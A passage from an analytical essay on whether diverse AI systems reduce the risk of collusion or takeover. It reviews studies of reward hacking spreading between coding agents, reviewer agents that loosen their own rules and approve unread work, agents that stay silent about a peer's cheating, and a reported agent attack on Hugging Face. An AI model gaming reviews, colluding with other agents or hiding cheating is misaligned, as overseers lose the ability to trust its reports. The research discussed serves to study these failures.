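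Cheating can also spread between models from different developers. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that agents based on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat, through shared code, plans or memory. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, but the ranking was reversed in Vaid's own experiments. A buyer therefore can't assume that one company's models will always resist copying cheats.

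### Reviewers that stop checking

Reviewers can also become less reliable without seeing anyone cheat. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a test designed by Shi and colleagues to study pairs of agents that check each other's work. In each of ten rounds, both agents complete a task and then accept or reject the other's result. The rule is to accept only after reading the other agent's complete work log. But the logs are thousands of characters long and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule always requires them to reject.

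The scoring gives agents a reason to break the rule against accepting unread work. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on the work is right, and the work is correct 87% of the time. Accepting unread work therefore earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earns 1.3. Agents follow the rule at first, then learn that their rejections were scored as wrong and write themselves notes that loosen the rule. In Shi and colleagues' data, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote such a note before they first accepted unread work. Across ten models, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% to 85%. It was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks.

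Both studies call this collusion, and a few pairs made an explicit agreement, but most cases are closer to common-cause failure because the two agents respond in the same way to the same bad incentive. An agent gains as much from accepting whether or not its partner accepts, so neither has to trust the other or expect a favour.

Each of these pairs consisted of two instances of one model. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a shorter version of the test to compare them with mixed pairs. It is one of the few direct tests of whether having different developers helps prevent collusion. Cahyono counted how many pairs accepted each other's work unread in at least two of five rounds. In some pairs both agents were new, and in others one had already learned the habit with an earlier partner.

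| Pair | Both agents new | One agent already had the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT | 2 of 15 | 15 of 30 |
| Two Gemini | 4 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Two DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT and Gemini | 3 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 14 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The new mixed pairs did about as well as the average of their two members. A DeepSeek agent paired with a GPT agent did better than two DeepSeek agents and worse than two GPT agents, because GPT was stricter. Using two different models gave little extra protection, much as in Lee's pricing markets. Replacing one agent in a lax pair with a rival company's model also failed to restore proper checking in 69 of 90 cases.

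The habit was also easy to break by wiping both agents' memories and stopping the reward for accepting, or by removing the limit on messages. Once the complete logs could get through, agents that had been approving unread work accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty results, so they had no lasting tendency to protect their partners.

Training can help too. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with rewards based on the evidence behind its verdicts, and the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unread work fell from 65% to 1%. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted unread work in only 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. The two agents shared nearly all their training, so a bank might gain more from one reviewer with the right extra training than from a second supplier.

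### Informing on others and failing to help

Some AI agents do report cheating by other agents. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a cheating peer and checked whether they mentioned the cheating in their final reports. Claude Opus mentioned it in 90% of its reports, or 97% when it expected an auditor, and Claude Sonnet in 87% either way. The other models mentioned it in 0% to 20% of theirs. Across all the models, expecting an auditor made no significant difference.

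Such a wide gap supports buying from several companies, provided at least one sells a model that reports cheating. Ten systems that each report cheating 10% of the time would expose it 65% of the time if they acted independently, less often than a single Claude Opus agent did. For premise 6 (secrecy), the system most likely to report cheating can therefore matter more than the number of systems in the group.

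The result also helps to interpret the silence of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, none of which warned a person. Those agents had no obvious place to report a problem, whereas the agents in this experiment had to write a report anyway. Most of the non-Claude models still stayed silent about the cheating, which suggests that a report button alone might not have changed much at Hugging Face. Reporting a teammate's cheating on a test is also a small step compared with exposing a plot that the agent itself would profit from.

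Agents can also fail to cooperate even when cooperating has no downside for them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight widely used models from several providers in a game where each agent needed information that others held. Agents lost nothing by sending it and were told to maximise the group's success. Some models still withheld it, though they gained nothing by doing so. This is evidence against the idea that AIs naturally work together, but it may not hold for future models, since developers are now training their models for teamwork.

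### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests premise 5, that systems with different goals gain little by cooperating against people. Vaid's agents had no conflicting interests, and the peers in the shutdown study couldn't offer anything in return. The agents in Cahyono's mixed pairs came from different developers, but both had the same points as their goal, and neither could earn any by exposing the other.

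A proper test would use models with separate origins and conflicting goals, and would offer them both a real gain from collusion and a reward for exposing it. For example, four models, each from a different company, could audit a firm's accounts for four departments that each want a larger share of the budget. If all four models hid a loss, every department would get more money. Any model could report the others and win a larger share for its own department. Researchers would also run the test with four copies of one model and vary the reward for reporting.

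They could also measure independence directly. Suppose each model stays silent 80% of the time when tested with partners that always keep quiet. If the four decide independently, all four should stay silent in about 41% of the runs (0.8^4). A figure near 41% for the mixed team and near 80% for the copies would be good evidence that diversity helps. If both figures were near 80%, buying from four companies would not have made the models' decisions more independent.

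Two papers have already proposed ways to reward agents that report collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a pool of money for agents whose reports an overseer can verify. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), agents pay deposits in advance, and an informer with valid evidence receives the deposits of the agents it exposes. An agent that makes an unfounded accusation loses a deposit of its own. If ten conspirators had each deposited 5, one could collect 45 by exposing the other nine, so the incentive to inform would grow with the number of conspirators.

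Giving the models conflicting goals is harder. A model whose instructions simply tell it to favour one department may easily abandon that goal or treat the exercise as a game. Experimenters could fine-tune each model to favour its department, but they would then be studying goals they had chosen. The systems that worry Hubinger would have acquired their goals by accident, and if their training was similar, those goals might conflict much less.

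## Whether many diverse systems lower the total risk

If researchers ran the missing experiment and found that models from different companies rarely collude, people would have less reason to fear a joint plot. But having many systems could still increase the total risk, because any one of them might do great harm alone.

Imagine that every separately trained model has a 1% chance of acquiring a dangerous aim that nobody notices. If N models are independent,

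chance that at least one is dangerous = 1 − 0.99^N

Extra models raise the risk if one dangerous model can cause a disaster alone, as with the border posts, and lower it if a disaster requires more than half of the models to be dangerous, as with the vault keys. The table also shows the risk if the models partly share their faults, using the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5.

| Number of models | At least one dangerous, independent | More than half dangerous, independent | At least one dangerous, correlation 0.5 | More than half dangerous, correlation 0.5 |
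|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 18% | almost 0 | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The joint risk is close to zero if the models are independent, but if they are correlated, moving from one model to twenty cuts it by only about a third and more than triples the chance that at least one model is dangerous.

Which effect matters more depends on how much damage one model can do. A single model that runs everything has a 1% chance of taking everything. Twenty independent models would cause 0.2 lone disasters on average and practically no joint ones. The twenty models are therefore safer if a lone disaster would do less than a twentieth of the damage of a joint one (0.01 ÷ 0.2). A bank theft would do far less damage than that, but a pandemic that killed most people would do far more.

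Both types of danger are real. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions cyberattacks and new bioweapons as examples of deliberate misuse, and a criminal needs only one model that will help. But seizing a country's army, banks and power grid, and then holding them against every other AI, would probably take many systems. The attack on Hugging Face falls between these cases, since the investigators doubted that one agent could have done all of it.

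The calculation so far assumes that the other models do nothing. Suppose instead that each of them has a 10% chance of stopping a dangerous model in time, independently of the rest:

expected number of lone disasters = N × 0.01 × 0.9^(N − 1)

The total risk is 0.01 with one model, 0.039 with ten, 0.027 with twenty and 0.003 with fifty. Adding models first raises the risk and then lowers it, provided defenders can stop an attack. An AI that monitors payments can freeze a stolen transfer, for example, but nobody can recall a virus after its release.

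### The case for systems that correct each other

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, make a full case for relying on such defenders. They argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI will do what people want, so developers should build many systems that reason differently and have partly different goals. For example, one might follow strict rules while another looks for the best outcome. They call this "agentic neurodivergence". King's College London, announcing the work in *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), compares the approach to a natural ecosystem, in which other systems could counterbalance one that became harmful.

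The impossibility claim relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, imagine an AI agent that runs another program in the background. The agent's answers settle if that program stops and keep changing if it never does. A program that could tell, for every agent, whether its answers will settle could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist.

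That argument works, but it has little to do with safety, because a system can settle on a harmful answer or keep changing its answers without harming anyone. The result also covers every possible agent, including ones designed to be unpredictable, whereas a developer needs a guarantee only about its own. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar impossibility result and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that no method can check every possible AI, but that developers can build an AI from parts already proved safe. In one design, a checker examines each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. This works only for systems that always finish running, and the hard part is still writing a checker that captures what people want.

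The proof also fits badly with the proposed remedy. According to the supplement, it makes steering an AI "equally impossible", yet the paper recommends that people and friendly AIs steer harmful ones. If the proof ruled out control by a developer, it would also rule out control by a rival AI. In practice, neither needs a method that works in every conceivable case.

The supplement adds that if the agents' objectives are unrelated, the chance of all of them becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. That follows only if the agents are independent, which different objectives don't guarantee. It also leaves out the harm that one agent could do alone.

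Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran debates on ten ethical topics, such as universal basic income and the exploitation of natural resources, and analysed 1,029 comments. In one group, a human expert tried to push commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, towards extreme positions. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to provoke the other open models. The researchers used a stability score to track changes in the meaning, tone and complexity of each model's comments.

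The commercial models rarely shifted, while the open models shifted often. The open models' comments fell into more than 12 clusters of meaning, compared with at most five for the commercial models. The researchers concluded that open models form a more resilient ecosystem because they are less likely to converge on one harmful opinion. They think commercial models would be harder to correct if already misaligned.

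The comparison isn't clean. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, that the open models probably varied more partly because they faced two provokers instead of one. The "proprietary" group also included Meta's open-weight LLaMA, which the human influenced more than any other model in the group.

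A more serious problem is that a model can be easy to influence without being able to correct others. Two of the open models often agreed with the provokers, one of which proposed putting AI in charge to protect nature. A harmful AI could recruit such models as easily as a helpful one could, much as cheating spread through teams of coding agents. The proposal needs other systems to restrain a harmful one, but none of the debates started with a harmful system that the others then restrained.

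The paper identifies malicious people as the primary risk, and models that are easy to lead are also easier to misuse. Hector Zenil, its senior author, described the results as a proof of principle and not "a finished governance blueprint" in an interview for *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment* (Dolan, 2026).

### More developers and less caution

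Kaj Sotala, who blogs as xuenay (2016), doubted that rival AIs would protect people. Even if every project is careful, having more projects makes it more likely that at least one will fail to contain its AI. Competition can also make each project less careful. If the first developer to deploy the most effective AI can dominate the others, a developer that pauses for safety work or accepts safeguards that reduce performance may never get to deploy its own.

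In the earlier example, if the rush raised each model's chance of being dangerous from 1% to 2%, the chance that at least one of twenty independent models was dangerous would rise from 18% to 33%. The models would probably also become less independent, because developers in a hurry tend to skip the same tests.

Sotala also thought it far from obvious that people could benefit by playing AIs off against each other, since the AIs might harm people while fighting. For instance, two AIs fighting over a region's electricity could both attack power stations that its hospitals need, even if neither wanted to harm the patients. Sotala thought superintelligent AIs would be more likely to manipulate people than to be manipulated by them.

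Systems can do damage together even when none of them is hostile or faulty. Sotala cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Trading programs that reacted to one another helped cause the crash. *Institutional AI* also warns that agents which seem aligned in isolation may drift into harmful schemes as they communicate and interact repeatedly. Variety among systems can make such interactions harder to predict.

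These are good reasons not to treat having more developers as a safety measure in itself. But in Sotala's model of the future, having few AIs helps only if their developers take the time to make them safe, or accept safeguards that make them less effective. Sotala also thought that one developer was unlikely to keep a lead for long, and the small gaps between leading companies in 2026 support that view. People may therefore have to manage the risks of having many developers even if they would prefer fewer.

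### Losing influence without a plot

Competition could also harm people even if no AI is plotting and every AI does roughly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work and so can't neglect people for long. In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product goes to labour.

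If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A company that has a person approve each decision loses customers to a faster rival that doesn't. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so businesses respond less to what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI also produces more of the culture that shapes what people believe and value.

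Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters might try to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money on lobbying and changing public opinion. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy grows quickly.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, examines a similar problem on a small scale, where a chatbot leaves its user with distorted beliefs or with value judgements that aren't really their own. If teams of people and AIs outperform people working alone despite this problem, a growing share of important work could drift away from human values.

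Diversity among AI systems does nothing to stop gradual disempowerment, because competition drives it. A hundred honest AI suppliers might even speed it up. The main question is whether gradual disempowerment would leave everybody powerless.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans probably wouldn't all lose power if AIs were well aligned. If AIs earn no wages, income goes to the people who own the companies and machines, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. Most people might lose influence, but owners and political leaders would keep theirs unless the AIs were misaligned. The essay's rough guess is that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Because the process would be slow, people could respond once they understood it better.

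One of the scenario's authors answered in the comments that owning something in name doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Similarly, an AI that works for a government might serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. England and France each executed one, which makes their history look more like a violent takeover than a slow drift.

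*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the trend could change or reverse. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval before the AI exists. People's ability to respond is a convincing reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. It is less reassuring about safety, because the upheaval could itself be dangerous, and a country that restrained its AI might fall behind one that didn't.

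Having fewer AI developers would make gradual disempowerment easier to stop, but it would also leave a handful of people with enormous power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is reassuring partly because it expects a few dozen people to control the leading companies and governments, few enough that they should be able to agree to stop. When the essay tries to make the scenario as plausible as possible, it assumes about twenty leading developers, hundreds of companies selling AI products and several rival power blocs.

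### Keeping systems different on purpose

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want organisations to preserve a variety of AI systems and avoid a "monoculture" in how developers align them. Governments could pursue this in several ways, which would have quite different effects on failures of single systems and failures of many systems together.

One option is to make hospitals, banks and power companies use models from more than one developer. The benefit depends on how they combine the models. Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of being dangerous, independent of the other. If either can act alone, the chance that at least one is dangerous is almost 2%. If both must approve every important action, the chance that both are dangerous is 0.01%. If the risks instead have a correlation of 0.3, close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured for ordinary errors between model families, the chance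 that both are dangerous is about 0.3%, which is still less than a third of the risk from a single model.

Requiring both models to approve each request causes more false alarms. If each model independently blocks 5% of sound requests, the pair blocks nearly 10%. An organisation would also have to pay for a second model, perhaps a weaker one. But this use of diversity reduces joint failures without letting an extra system act alone, and it needs only a few good developers.

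Open-weight models let far more people build and study AI, and the King's researchers favour them for their variety. But most new adaptations come from a few base models, so openness can add many products that aren't very independent of each other. Openness also makes it harder to prevent failures of individual systems, because anyone who downloads a model can try to train away its safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copies. Sotala, again drawing on Bostrom, adds that openness leads to many AIs only if the necessary hardware is cheap. Otherwise, a few wealthy organisations can still monopolise AI for a while.

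Competition policy could preserve more developers by blocking mergers or by stopping cloud companies from favouring their own AI. This would limit the power of any one company, but it could also keep careless developers in business. Suppose a new developer's model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Adding it to twenty independent models with a 1% chance each raises the chance that at least one is dangerous from 18% to 26%. The extra protection against joint failure may be tiny. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, even an increase from five careful developers to twenty lowers the risk of joint failure only from 0.8% to 0.7%.

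On these figures, a few careful developers whose training methods really differ are better than many who copy each other. Regulators could set a minimum safety standard and let any company that met it compete. They might enforce it through the supply of advanced chips, which a few companies control. But a costly standard would tend to protect the largest companies. Regulators would also have to inspect training data and methods that developers now keep secret, because five companies could all meet the standard and still have models with the same hidden fault.
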